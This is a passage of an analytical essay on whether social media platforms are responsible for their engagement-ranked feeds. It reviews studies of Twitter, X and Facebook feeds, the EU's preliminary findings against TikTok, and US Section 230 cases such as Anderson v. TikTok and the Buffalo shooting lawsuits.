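People may also seek out material that critics blame on the algorithm. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), an audit of Twitter's ranking, also discusses YouTube, whose recommendations many researchers suspected of leading viewers step by step to politically extreme videos. It cites later studies which found that viewers often reached extreme channels through links from other sites and through their own subscriptions.

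Users can also turn the ranking off, at least in part. X offers a chronological feed, and the European Union's law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act (DSA), requires services such as TikTok to offer a feed that isn't personalised. TikTok says it gives users "direct and intuitive control over their content experience", according to Boston 25 News' *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*.

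A user also chooses what to do with a post. If she reposts a rumour she knows is false, she is responsible for spreading it, even though the ranking put it in front of her.

However, the user's position is only partly like a loan officer's. The officer sees the application she is deciding on, but the user sees 35 posts and none of the thousands of candidates that the system rejected. The user can turn down a post but can't ask for the one ranked 36th. She also doesn't know how her behaviour will affect her feed. If she stares at a photograph of a car crash for ten seconds, the platform may show her more like it, although she never meant to ask for them. Blaming someone fairly requires that they had authority, information, time and skill, and the user has only a little authority and almost no information.

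A user's choices can also excuse the platform only for what happens to her. If the feed spreads a false rumour about her neighbour, it affects someone who has not agreed to anything and may not even have an account.

### What people react to and what they want

The argument from choice assumes that people's behaviour shows what they want. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan model users with inconsistent preferences, whose quick, impulsive side (System 1) can want something that their reflective side (System 2) does not.

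Suppose a user means to spend ten minutes on an app. One change to the ranking adds news from her friends, and she happily stays for twenty. Another adds quarrels between strangers, and she stays for twenty but wishes she hadn't. The platform records twenty minutes in both cases, so it needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as what she says afterwards. Milli and colleagues mention another model, by Agarwal and others, which is based on when users return to the platform, on the theory that returning reflects a more considered choice than continuing to scroll.

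Milli and colleagues looked for such a conflict on Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users and had them install a browser extension, which collected the first ten tweets the engagement ranking would have shown each person. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, including on whether they wanted to see tweets like them.

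Overall, participants preferred the engagement-ranked tweets, but only by 0.06 standard deviations. Among political tweets, they preferred the chronological ones, by 0.18. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, each by 0.24, and participants felt worse about the other side after reading them. The difference in anger was among the largest, at 0.47. If anger follows a bell curve across tweets, the average ranked tweet was angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones.

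Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking. They therefore stayed longer on a feed whose political tweets they liked less, which fits the model of inconsistent preferences. But this doesn't prove that they acted on impulse. Someone may deliberately reply to a tweet she dislikes, because she thinks a false claim needs an answer.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found some evidence of this. In autumn 2024 they collected the feeds of 715 American users of X and used a language model to label the values in each post, such as tradition or caring for others. They scored how closely these matched the values each user claimed to hold, from 1 (the same order of importance) to −1 (the reverse order).

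Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well (0.30), but the posts the algorithm favoured from those accounts ran slightly against their values (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and it disappeared for Republicans when the study was repeated.

Epstein and colleagues think replies may explain this. People tended to like and repost posts that matched their values, but their replies matched less well, and Democrats replied slightly more often to posts that clashed with their values. Under Twitter's 2023 weights, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like, so a Democrat who argued with a post she found offensive would see more posts like it. The behavioral data come from only 961 actions by 149 participants, and Epstein and colleagues say the explanation still needs an experimental test. It fits what X's head of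 product said in August about angry replies. But under the weights X published that month, a reply counted only ten times as much as a like, so the effect may now be weaker.

If the explanation is right, it considerably weakens the case against users. The Democrat is responsible for what she wrote when she chose to argue, but she did not choose to receive more offensive posts. People at the platform decided to treat a reply as a sign that she wanted them.

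A platform could instead rank posts by stated preference. Milli and colleagues simulated this by sorting each participant's roughly twenty tweets by whether the participant wanted to see such tweets, and keeping the top ten. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement ranking, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the participant's political opponents and fewer attacks on the participant's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement ranking.

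People may sincerely want a feed that flatters their own side, so giving them what they ask for won't necessarily make politics less hostile. Milli and colleagues tested a variant that used hostility to break ties, placing the calmer of two equally wanted tweets first. This greatly reduced hostile tweets without showing people more from their own side. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, about half of them picked by the engagement ranking. A platform with millions of posts could probably find more civil tweets from opponents.

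### Buttons and defaults

If behaviour is a poor guide to what people want, they need another way to tell the platform, and many apps have a "not interested" button. In November 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, preliminarily found that TikTok's "For You" feed broke the law. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*, the Commission thinks pressing the button may not be enough to change the feed, because the algorithm gives more weight to watch time than to requests to see less of something. Boston 25 News reported that TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate".

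A simple experiment could measure how well a "not interested" button works. Researchers could take two similar groups of people who watch the same videos about dieting and have only one group press the button. If that group then got 40 diet videos a week and the other group got 50, the button would have removed a fifth of them. Most users who press it presumably expect it to remove more.

On X, a post's score depends on the predicted chance that the user will press the button, so pressing it once matters mainly if that changes the model's predictions, which the user can't see.

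Users can switch to a feed that isn't personalised, but few do on TikTok. An unnamed Commission official told Politico that only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose it, according to Világgazdaság's *Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok* (2026), an article in a Hungarian business newspaper. The article doesn't specify whether the figure covers only the EU, where the DSA requires the option, or how the official arrived at it.

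The alternative feed seems to have been much more popular on X than on TikTok. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, surveyed active American X users in 2023 and found that 24% were using the chronological feed and 76% the default algorithmic feed. Users could switch between the two feeds using separate tabs. The respondents may not be typical of X's users, and the two apps offer different alternatives. A chronological feed on X still shows the accounts a person has chosen, while a TikTok feed without personalisation loses most of what makes the app appealing.

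The 0.2% figure doesn't show how many people like TikTok's ranking. Some of the other 99.8% surely do, but others may not know about the alternative or may have tried it and found it dull. Even users who have compared the two feeds and prefer the personalised one have not chosen how it works. Someone might want a feed based on her interests but not on how long she watches each video. The Commission has suggested that TikTok stop using viewing time in this way, according to The Straits Times' *EU tells TikTok to change ‘harmful’ For You feed*. Until TikTok offers such a feed, she can only choose whichever of the two existing feeds is closer to what she wants.

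### Switching the algorithm off and on

The studies of Twitter and X discussed so far show what the ranking selects. To find out how it affects people over time, researchers have to change their feeds. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. Guess and others published the results in 2023. According to Gauthier and colleagues, these users spent less time on the platforms and saw substantially different political content, but there was no detectable effect on their polarisation or political attitudes. Milli and colleagues report that the researchers measured these attitudes between two weeks and three months after the experiment started.

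Gauthier and colleagues suspected that switching an algorithm off might not undo the effects of switching it on. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had used the chronological feed before the study and 3,759 the algorithmic one. The researchers could therefore compare people who switched in either direction with similar people who kept the same feed.

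The table gives the differences in percentage points. None of those in the last column is statistically significant.

| | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republicans' policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
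| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on Gauthier and colleagues' index, which combined all the questions about policy and current events. That is a small effect for one person, though it could matter in a close election if it applied to millions. Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off significantly changed which party people identified with, how they felt about the two parties, or their wellbeing.

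Gauthier and colleagues attribute the result in the last column to the accounts people followed. The algorithm favoured conservative posts and showed fewer from traditional news media. People who switched to it began to follow conservative activists, and people who later switched it off kept following them, so their chronological feeds continued to show those activists' posts. A shortage of participants does not explain the result, since the group in that column was three times as large as the other.

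This also matters for the argument about users' choices, because a ranking that suggests accounts to follow influences the user's list of followed accounts, as Milli and colleagues acknowledge. Both Milli and Epstein used that list as a baseline because it looks like a record of what the user chose. If the ranking has influenced the list, switching to the chronological feed does not give the user the feed she would have had if she had never seen the ranking.

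The effects of switching the algorithm on were measured in people who had chosen to avoid it, who may have reacted more strongly than a typical new user would. The estimates are also imprecise. The 5.5-point increase in the view that the Trump investigations were unacceptable could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 10.2 points. X has also replaced its ranking system since 2023, so the political direction of the effect may have changed.

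Piccardi and others, in a study published in *Science* in 2025, changed only part of the ranking. Without the company's help, they used a browser extension to move posts up or down people's X feeds if the posts expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to political opponents. Gauthier and colleagues report that this affected how people felt about the opposing party, whereas switching entire feeds had not done so in either the Meta experiment or their own.

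Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment that compared three complete rankings over two months. One imitated the engagement ranking of platforms such as X, and another was chronological. The third gave less prominence to people who post constantly and to posts likely to be toxic, and more to posts likely to encourage constructive discussion. The researchers analysed about 20 million posts and surveyed participants every week. They reported that the third ranking reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable. If that result holds on a large commercial platform, companies will find it harder to claim that users don't want a less hostile feed.

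### Why the results differ

The results of the Meta and X experiments are more consistent than they seem. The Meta researchers took people off an algorithmic feed and found no change in their political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues found none either when they did the same on X. They found an effect only when they switched the algorithm on, which the Meta researchers didn't test.

A chronological feed also differs from a ranked one in many ways. It might contain fewer angry posts but more politics overall, and the effects of these two changes could cancel out. Piccardi and others moved only the posts they thought would increase hostility, so other changes were unlikely to hide the effect. This may be why they found a change in people's feelings towards the other party and the studies of chronological feeds did not.

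Results also depend on what researchers ask and when. Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt about their opponents immediately after each tweet. The Meta researchers asked weeks or months later, when brief irritation would have faded. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers on the X experiment works, suggests that opinions on current issues shift more easily than party loyalties, which may take much longer than seven weeks to change. For example, someone can become more critical of Zelensky and still support the same party.

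Facebook in 2020 and X in 2023 also had different people posting on them and different owners, who may have wanted different things from their feeds. An effect found on one is therefore weak evidence about the other, or about TikTok, where people mostly watch videos.

None of these experiments can show what would happen if a platform changed the ranking for everyone. If a few thousand users switch to a chronological feed, politicians and journalists will keep writing for the ranking everyone else has, so those users will still see angry posts written to get replies. If the whole platform dropped the ranking, people might eventually write differently. Milli and colleagues make this point about the Meta experiment and their own audit. The long-term effect of ranking on what people post could be larger than any effect researchers have measured in individual users, or it could be negligible.

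### Compulsive use and harm to minors

There is good evidence that engagement ranking makes people use a platform more. Gauthier and colleagues found this when they switched the algorithm on, the Meta researchers found that people used the platforms less without it, and Twitter's own tests support the same conclusion. But more use isn't necessarily compulsive use, which means roughly that a person keeps using an app when she would rather stop. A ranking that showed people better posts would also increase their use.

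The Commission believes that TikTok's design encourages compulsive use. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that the app's endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations broke the DSA (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It argued that constantly rewarding people with new videos puts them into "autopilot mode", which research shows may lead to compulsive behaviour. The Commission also accused TikTok of disregarding warning signs in its own data, such as how much time minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it (IT-Online, *European Commission calls out TikTok's 'addictive' algorithm*, 2026). It thought that the app's time limits were too easy to dismiss and that its parental controls required too much time and skill from parents.

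These signs are worth measuring, but they aren't conclusive. A teenager who opens TikTok at two in the morning may be unable to stop, or may already be awake for another reason. Because the Commission considered all the features together, its findings can't show how much of the problem comes from the ranking. Notifications, for example, might bring a teenager back even if the videos were in random order.

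The Commission's later findings concern the ranking itself. The more someone interacts with videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them the feed recommends, and the Commission says these "rabbit holes" can harm mental health, especially among minors and vulnerable adults (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). An official said the investigation had focused on mental health because the evidence was strongest there, according to Világgazdaság.

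A feed that responds to viewing time plausibly shows more sad videos to teenagers who spend longer watching them. Harm from those videos is harder to demonstrate. If a survey finds that teenagers with many sad videos in their feeds are less happy than others, the videos may have made them unhappy. They may also have been unhappy already and watched more sad videos, which led the algorithm to select more of them. Both may be true.

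Researchers could learn more by randomly giving some teenagers a feed with fewer of these videos. That would be easier to justify than giving others more, and platforms can already do it. The experiments described above didn't test this. Milli and colleagues studied only adults, and the Meta researchers focused on an election. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on wellbeing, but their experiment covered seven weeks on X, so it is weak evidence about 13-year-olds on TikTok.

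The Commission's findings are also provisional. TikTok can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission makes a final decision. It is fair to treat the findings as a serious allegation by a regulator that has seen some of the company's internal documents, but not yet as proof that the feed harms children.

The uncertainty about harm does not make children responsible for their feeds. The case for holding users responsible is weaker for children than for adults, because children have less practice at recognising when to stop. A 13-year-old who watches one video after another about weight loss can hardly be expected to understand how her viewing affects what the algorithm shows her.

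### From an average to one person

Even a perfect experiment would measure the feed's average effect, not its effect on a particular person. Gauthier and colleagues found that 25.2% of the people they moved to the algorithmic feed considered the investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Most of the people in the first group who held this view would therefore probably have held it anyway.

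If the algorithm led nobody to drop this view, it made the difference for about 5.5 of the 25.2 points, or roughly one in five of the people who held the view. If it led some people to drop the view, it must have led more than 5.5% of the group to adopt it. For example, if 3% of the group dropped the view because of the algorithm, then 8.5% must have adopted it for the same reason, which is about a third of those who held it at the end. We can't determine from the experiment which of these is right or whose minds changed.

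The same is true of harm. If a study found that a ranked feed raised the share of teenagers who sleep badly, a teenager with insomnia could not prove from that result alone that the feed had caused it.

A feed can harm some users even if its average effect is zero. Suppose a feed lowers the wellbeing of 5% of users by ten points on some scale and raises that of another 50% by one point. The losses and gains cancel out, so an experiment would find no average effect, although one user in twenty was much worse off. Researchers can look for such people by analysing groups separately, for example teenagers who already had an eating disorder. But they have to know which groups to examine, and they need a large study to detect an effect in a small group.

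To judge one person's case, we would need evidence about that person, such as what the feed showed her and when, whether her sleep got worse before or after she began using it heavily, what else was happening in her life, and whether she slept better when she stopped. Some of this is in her medical records, and her family may remember more. The platform has the best record of what it showed her, and could check whether it had information at the time that she was in trouble.

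Even all of this might not be enough, because nobody can observe how the same teenager would have slept with a different feed. But if the platform's staff knew the ranking was likely to harm some teenagers and had no good reason to leave it unchanged, they can still be to blame for taking that risk, like the bank that released an untested model.

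## Whether American law treats the ranking as the platform's own act

A teenager's parents might gather good evidence that her feed kept her awake at night and that the platform's staff knew it could. In an American court, the platform will usually begin by arguing that a federal law, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, protects it from the claim whatever the evidence. Whether the law covers ranking depends on whether a platform that puts one post above another is only publishing what other people wrote or is doing something of its own.

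### What Section 230 protects

Under the law's main provision, as quoted on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, no one who provides an online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. Suppose a user falsely posts that a local baker puts sawdust in his bread. The baker can sue the user for defamation, but not the platform. If one of the platform's employees wrote the post as part of her job, the baker could sue the platform too, because the words would be the company's own.

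Congress passed Section 230 to overturn a 1995 ruling against Prodigy, an early online service. Prodigy had voluntarily screened and edited some offensive posts, so a New York court treated it as a publisher and held it liable for defamatory posts it had missed. A service that removed nothing would have been safer. Section 230 lets a company take down some posts without becoming liable for the rest. Newspapers have no such protection, so someone defamed in a printed letter can sue the paper as well as the letter's writer.

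Someone who sues over a feed can try to avoid Section 230 in two ways. She can argue that the ranking is partly the platform's own speech, so her claim isn't only about other people's information. Or she can argue that her claim is about a badly designed product, like a car with faulty brakes, and not about publishing. Northrop's *An Evaluation of Recommendation-Based Algorithms in the Context of Gonzalez v. Google* explains that the Supreme Court did not decide in *Gonzalez v. Google* whether Section 230 covers recommendations. Lower courts have had to answer that question themselves, and they disagree.

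### An editor's job done by software

In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), victims of Hamas attacks and their families argued that Facebook's algorithms had recommended Hamas's posts to people likely to be interested in them. A federal appeals court in New York held that a platform keeps its immunity as a publisher when its algorithms recommend posts, according to Midpage's case summary *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. The court's chief judge, Robert Katzmann, disagreed in part. In his view, a platform that suggests a new friend or group to someone is sending its own message.

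The Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia, the Carolinas and two neighbouring states, reached the same result as *Force* in *M.P. v. Meta Platforms Inc* (2025). A white supremacist killed M.P.'s father and eight other people at a church in Charleston in 2015, and she argued that Facebook had radicalised the killer through the content it recommended to him. The judges regarded recommending a group as an editorial act that Facebook had merely automated. They conceded that Facebook directs racist content to receptive users to maximise its profits, Mondaq reports, but thought only Congress could narrow the law. The Supreme Court declined to hear M.P.'s appeal.

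These courts were right that automation alone doesn't change the nature of a decision. If an editor can choose the top story on a page, a company that writes a program to choose it is still editing. A bank that automates its lending has to answer for the refusals because they remain its own acts. Facebook's automated editing is also its own act, but Facebook doesn't have to answer for the results, only because Section 230 protects companies when they act as publishers.

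In 2026 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, also refused to treat recommendations differently. In *Doe 1 v. Meta*, members of the Rohingya, a persecuted Muslim minority in Myanmar, had sued Meta over Facebook's role in the violence against them. The judges held that the claims depended on what other people had posted. But two of them wrote separately that the court's earlier decisions were wrong, and one urged a larger panel to reconsider whether Section 230 covers recommendations at all.

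### A recommendation as TikTok's own speech

Those two judges preferred the reasoning in *Anderson v. TikTok*, which the Third Circuit decided in August 2024. Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old girl, died after attempting the "Blackout Challenge", a dare that people filmed themselves doing. TikTok had recommended a video of the challenge on her "For You" page. According to the Federalist Society's *Let the Algorithm Speak*, the trial judge dismissed her mother's lawsuit in an opinion that distinguished content from the editorial tools that deliver it.

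The Third Circuit allowed much of the case to continue. It relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a Supreme Court ruling from the previous month that treated a platform's selection and ordering of posts as the platform's own expression. The Third Circuit reasoned that TikTok's recommendations were therefore TikTok's speech, as well as the speech of whoever made the videos. Section 230 protects a company only from liability for other people's information, so it did not protect TikTok from claims about its recommendations. The judges did not decide whether Section 230 would have protected TikTok if Nylah had found the video by searching for it.

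The ruling doesn't make TikTok liable for her death, because her mother still has to prove that TikTok was at fault and that this caused the death. A federal court in Delaware has already applied the same argument to a lawsuit against Meta by Mike Huckabee, the American ambassador to Israel. It treated Facebook's choice of which posts and advertisements appear at the top of a feed as Meta's own speech.

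A New York appeals court rejected *Anderson* in 2025 because of the liability it could create. Techdirt's *NY Appeals Court* quotes the judges' objection that almost every large platform recommends posts by algorithm. If that made the posts the platform's own, they reasoned, Facebook and YouTube would be liable for every defamatory statement by their users, which would restore the rule under which Prodigy lost.

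This is a serious problem for the Third Circuit's reasoning, though perhaps not for its result. The reasoning applies to a false rumour about a baker as easily as to a dangerous dare. A court could avoid that by asking what the platform itself did wrong. TikTok might have been careless in recommending choking videos to a child even though it isn't responsible for everything in the videos. The mother's claim would then depend on what TikTok knew about the challenge and the ages of the people who were shown it.

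Parents suing over a recommended video can get past Section 230 in Philadelphia, but probably not in Charleston, even with the same evidence.

### Whether a feed is only a mirror

*Moody* concerned laws in Florida and Texas that limited how large platforms could remove or demote posts. The First Amendment to the US Constitution prevents the government from controlling what people say, and Justice Elena Kagan wrote that it also protects a platform that compiles and orders other people's posts according to its own standards. The court sent both cases back to lower courts. *Anderson, Algorithms, and Section 230 After NetChoice* points out that Justice Samuel Alito and two colleagues considered Kagan's analysis dicta, meaning remarks that don't bind other courts. If they are right, the *Anderson* ruling has weaker support than it seems to.

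Kagan also left out feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave and apply no standards of the platform's own. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with her opinion but wrote separately to question whether such algorithms express anyone's views. A person who decides that hateful posts should not appear is expressing a view, but this is less clear when a program gives each user more of whatever the user seems to like. Calvert (2026), in *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230*, writes that lower courts are still examining how platforms' right to curate posts relates to algorithms and to Section 230. In August 2026 the court in *Meta v. Bonta*, a dispute between Meta and California's attorney general, called the personalised feed a mirror of users' interests.

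The comparison to a mirror is partly accurate, since a model like X's bases its predictions on people's behaviour. But the ranking also depends on weights that X's staff set. In the earlier example, cutting the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 1 reversed the order of two posts for the same user. A feed ranked without any standards would be unusual.

It is harder to say whether choosing a weight of 13.5 for replies expresses a view. A manager who raises the weight because she thinks conversation is good for people seems to be making an editorial judgement. If she raises it because a test showed that people spent longer on the app, it looks more like a business decision. TechFreedom (2026), a think tank that supports the platforms, describes algorithms as a way for companies to carry out their editorial judgements at scale. That description fits the first motive better than the second, and we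 can't tell from the published code which one was behind the weight.

The mirror argument could both hurt and help platforms. If a feed isn't speech, the First Amendment protects it less, so states can regulate it more easily. But the Third Circuit's reasoning also fails, because it depends on the feed being TikTok's speech. A feed that expresses nothing might still be the platform's act, just as refusing a loan is a bank's act even though it doesn't express an opinion about the applicant.

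### Claiming both protections

Platforms often rely on both laws at once. When someone sues them, they say that posts are other people's information, and when a state tries to regulate the feed, they say that it is their own expression. The New York court that rejected *Anderson* acknowledged that this left plaintiffs with nothing. It described the two laws as a "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose" proposition in the platforms' favour, according to Goldman (2025), in *Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Mass-Shooting*. The Third Circuit objected to companies taking responsibility for their sites when this brought constitutional protection and disclaiming it when it might bring liability. Alito similarly wrote in *Moody* that anyone who exercises editorial discretion accepts "reputational and legal responsibility" for what they edit.

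The platforms have a good answer to the charge of inconsistency, because choosing something isn't the same as writing it. The government may not decide which books a bookshop puts in its window, but the shop still isn't their author. Congress also expected companies to edit, and passed Section 230 so that services like Prodigy could remove offensive posts without becoming liable for the rest. A company that claims both protections is therefore using Section 230 much as Congress intended.

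However, the New York court went further than this argument allows by assuming that if a feed counts as the platform's own speech, the First Amendment will defeat the lawsuit. The First Amendment doesn't protect newspapers from every claim, and a paper that recklessly prints a false story can still lose a defamation case. If a platform were the author of its feed, it would, like a newspaper, have strong protection but could still lose some cases.

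Some supporters of liability think Section 230 shouldn't apply to ranking. *Shoot the Messenger*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, argues that recommendation algorithms are outside the law's original scope. Facebook introduced its ranked, personalised feed in 2009, 13 years after Congress passed the law. But the law's age doesn't settle the question, because its definitions already mention software that picks, chooses and organises content. Congress plainly expected services to select posts for their users, though not by using a model of each user's behaviour.

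Mike Masnick, who runs the technology site Techdirt, makes a practical case for immunity in *Yes, Section 230 Should Apply Equally To Algorithmic Recommendations*. He argues that most lawsuits over recommendations would fail anyway, so removing the protection would mainly make companies pay to win them. Large platforms could afford this, but individuals and small services could not. Suppose a gardening forum earns $200,000 a year and sorts its posts by the number of replies. It could survive paying $20,000 to have a weak case dismissed, but a three-year case costing $400,000 would force it to close, even though it was certain to win.

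Masnick's point about cost is persuasive for the gardening forum. For the largest platforms, it depends on whether the lawsuits would fail, and juries have recently found against those platforms in some cases. Congress could also give small services more protection than large ones, which it did not do in 1996.

The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, proposes a position between full immunity and none. A platform would be immune when its algorithm recommends illegal posts, unless the algorithm contributes to what makes them illegal in some way beyond spreading them more widely. A platform that shows a defamatory rumour to a million people would be immune because it has only amplified the rumour. A platform whose software hid housing advertisements from Black users would not be immune, because the software itself would be producing the illegal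 discrimination. The institute would also leave platforms liable for harmful design and engineering decisions that are separable from publishing. The decision to send a notification at two in the morning is probably separable. The weight a ranking algorithm gives to replies is much harder to classify, since it is an engineering decision whose only effect is to determine which posts people see.

### Lawsuits about design

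Many plaintiffs now avoid the argument about speech and sue over design. They rely on *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), which concerned a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. Teenagers died in a car crash after driving very fast, and their parents said the filter had encouraged them to speed. The Ninth Circuit let the parents sue because their claim didn't depend on anything another user had posted.

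About 2,400 lawsuits claim that social media companies designed their platforms to be addictive. The federal trial judge overseeing them refused to dismiss several of the claims, and Meta appealed before any trial. On 10 August 2026 a Ninth Circuit panel dismissed the appeals because it had no jurisdiction to hear them at that stage (Judge Nguyen, 2026, *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*). The ruling let the lawsuits proceed without deciding whether Section 230 covers them (Stanciuc, 2026, *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*). Meta can raise the issue again after it loses a case. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) that smaller services will now have to fight long cases before they can use Section 230, which was supposed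 to spare them such cases.

In one such case, a California state court jury in Los Angeles held Meta and YouTube responsible in March 2026 for harming a young woman's mental health and awarded her $6 million. The jurors assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. The features in dispute included endless scrolling and autoplaying videos. Meta asked the trial judge to throw out the verdict under Section 230, arguing that the woman was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms (Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*).

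Meta's distinction is less clear than it sounds, because people scroll compulsively only when there are posts to see. A fairer test is to imagine the same posts without the feature. If the woman would have put down her phone at midnight had the page ended, then endless scrolling kept her on it, whatever the videos were about. This test works well for scrolling, autoplay and notifications, but badly for ranking, because changing the ranking changes which posts she sees. A lawyer who argues that a feed was harmful because it kept choosing videos about weight loss is objecting to both a design decision and other people's videos.

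Plaintiffs also have to show that the feature harmed them in particular. A post in *addiction*, Masnick and Bode's page of Techdirt articles, notes that the woman in Los Angeles had suffered serious trauma at home, which could explain some of her distress. Masnick thinks many of these lawsuits exploit children for money. His example is a teenager who dropped his case shortly before trial, after he had to reveal that his father expected it to bring in a million dollars. That is a reason to doubt this family's claim, but it is weak evidence about the other 2,400.

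States don't have to prove harm to one person in the same way. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms. In August a judge found that Meta had also created a public nuisance, a harm to the community as a whole, and ordered it to pay another $567 million and adopt safety measures for young people (Jones, 2026, *Appeals court allows thousands of lawsuits against social media companies*). Both Meta and Google said they would appeal the verdicts against them. The claim that Meta misled consumers avoids much of the Section 230 difficulty because it concerns what Meta told the public about its own products.

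Also in August, Meta agreed to pay about $17 billion to settle with 47 states. The sum is large enough to affect what the company does, but because of the settlement, no court had to decide whether ranking a feed is publishing.

### The Buffalo shooting

On 14 May 2022 Payton Gendron, an 18-year-old white supremacist, killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Survivors and victims' families sued the companies whose sites he had used, arguing that the platforms' deliberately addictive design had helped to radicalise him. A trial judge let the cases go ahead in March 2024. In July 2025 an intermediate court, the Appellate Division, Fourth Department, dismissed them by three votes to two in *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), which rejected *Anderson*.

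The families had conceded that they couldn't sue over the racist posts themselves, so they sued over the product. The 2025 majority thought the product could not be separated from the posts, because Gendron would not have murdered anyone if he had become addicted to cooking tutorials or cat videos. The two dissenting judges accepted the families' description of their claims and saw no conflict with Section 230 or the First Amendment, according to Insurance Journal.

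The families then went to New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, which listed whether a social media platform is a product as one of the questions in the case (New York Court of Appeals' *Case Issue Statements* (2026)). Their lawyers at Gupta Wessler (2026) argued that the platforms were addictive regardless of content. Even if content contributed to what happened, they said, the companies' duty to design a safe product was not a publisher's duty.

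On 23 November 2026 the court ruled against the families by four votes to three, in an unsigned, six-paragraph opinion. It upheld the dismissal of the claims against Discord, 4chan, Amazon and Amazon's streaming service Twitch because the families had not specified which features of those sites were addictive. WXXI News' *Appeals court upholds dismissal of social media claims* reports that the majority relied on proximate cause for Meta, Google, YouTube, Reddit and Snap, and did not decide whether Section 230 protected them.

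A wrong is the proximate cause of a harm only if the harm is a natural and foreseeable result of it. A driver who runs a red light and hits a pedestrian has to compensate her for her injuries, but not for a burglary at her flat while she is in hospital. Somebody else's deliberate crime often breaks the causal connection, but not always. A landlord who leaves the front door broken in a building with frequent robberies may be liable for the next one. The majority held that Gendron's acts were "so extraordinary as to sever the causal chain", as The Straits Times' *Social media companies not liable for Buffalo mass shooting* quotes it.

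Judge Caitlin Halligan cast the fourth vote but wrote her own opinion. She agreed with the dissenters that the families had properly alleged wrongful design of addictive products, according to Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*. She also had little doubt that a plaintiff could connect a platform's design with harm to young users' mental health. But here the addiction had allegedly harmed the killer, who then researched and planned extensively before he harmed anyone else. She knew of no court that had held provocative content to be the proximate cause of a violent crime. She thought that if a correlation between using a platform and committing a harmful act were enough, companies could be liable for almost anything their users did.

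Halligan also noticed that the families kept returning to content, acknowledging that the racist posts were a necessary link between the platforms and the murders. She doubted that the court's existing test, which protects "traditional editorial functions", helps much in deciding whether Section 230 covers what modern platforms do.

Judge Jenny Rivera, joined by Chief Judge Rowan Wilson and Judge Shirley Troutman, dissented and would have let the families try to prove some of their claims. She thought a jury should decide whether mass shootings had become common enough to put the companies on notice that an addictive product might contribute to one. She noted that Gendron had called himself an online "addict" in his diary and written that his mental health had "seriously degraded", according to KSL's *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*.

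Rivera has the better argument about what the companies could foresee. A careful developer only needs to consider the type of harm, so it doesn't matter that nobody at Meta could have predicted an attack on that supermarket. By 2022 it was well known that some mass killers had absorbed their ideas online, and M.P.'s father had died seven years earlier. Halligan's stronger point is about causation. New York's attorney general had identified 4chan and Reddit as particular influences on Gendron, and 4chan doesn't rank its posts for each user. Gendron might have found the same ideas there even if no other site had ranked anything.

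To connect the platforms with a racist massacre, the families also had to rely on what Gendron read, which made Section 230 more likely to bar their claims. Relying on addiction alone reduced that risk, but then they could no longer explain why an addicted teenager would murder anyone, let alone choose Black victims. A teenager who sues over sleep lost to an endless feed doesn't face this problem, because the addiction itself is the harm.

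John Elmore, a lawyer for several of the families, complained that under Halligan's distinction Gendron could sue over his addiction while his victims could not. A court would probably find other reasons to refuse a murderer compensation, but Elmore is right that the distinction can seem to favor the wrong people. Users have at least some control over how they use a feed, whereas the people in the supermarket had none. Proximate cause limits how far a company's liability extends, regardless of which victims most deserve help.

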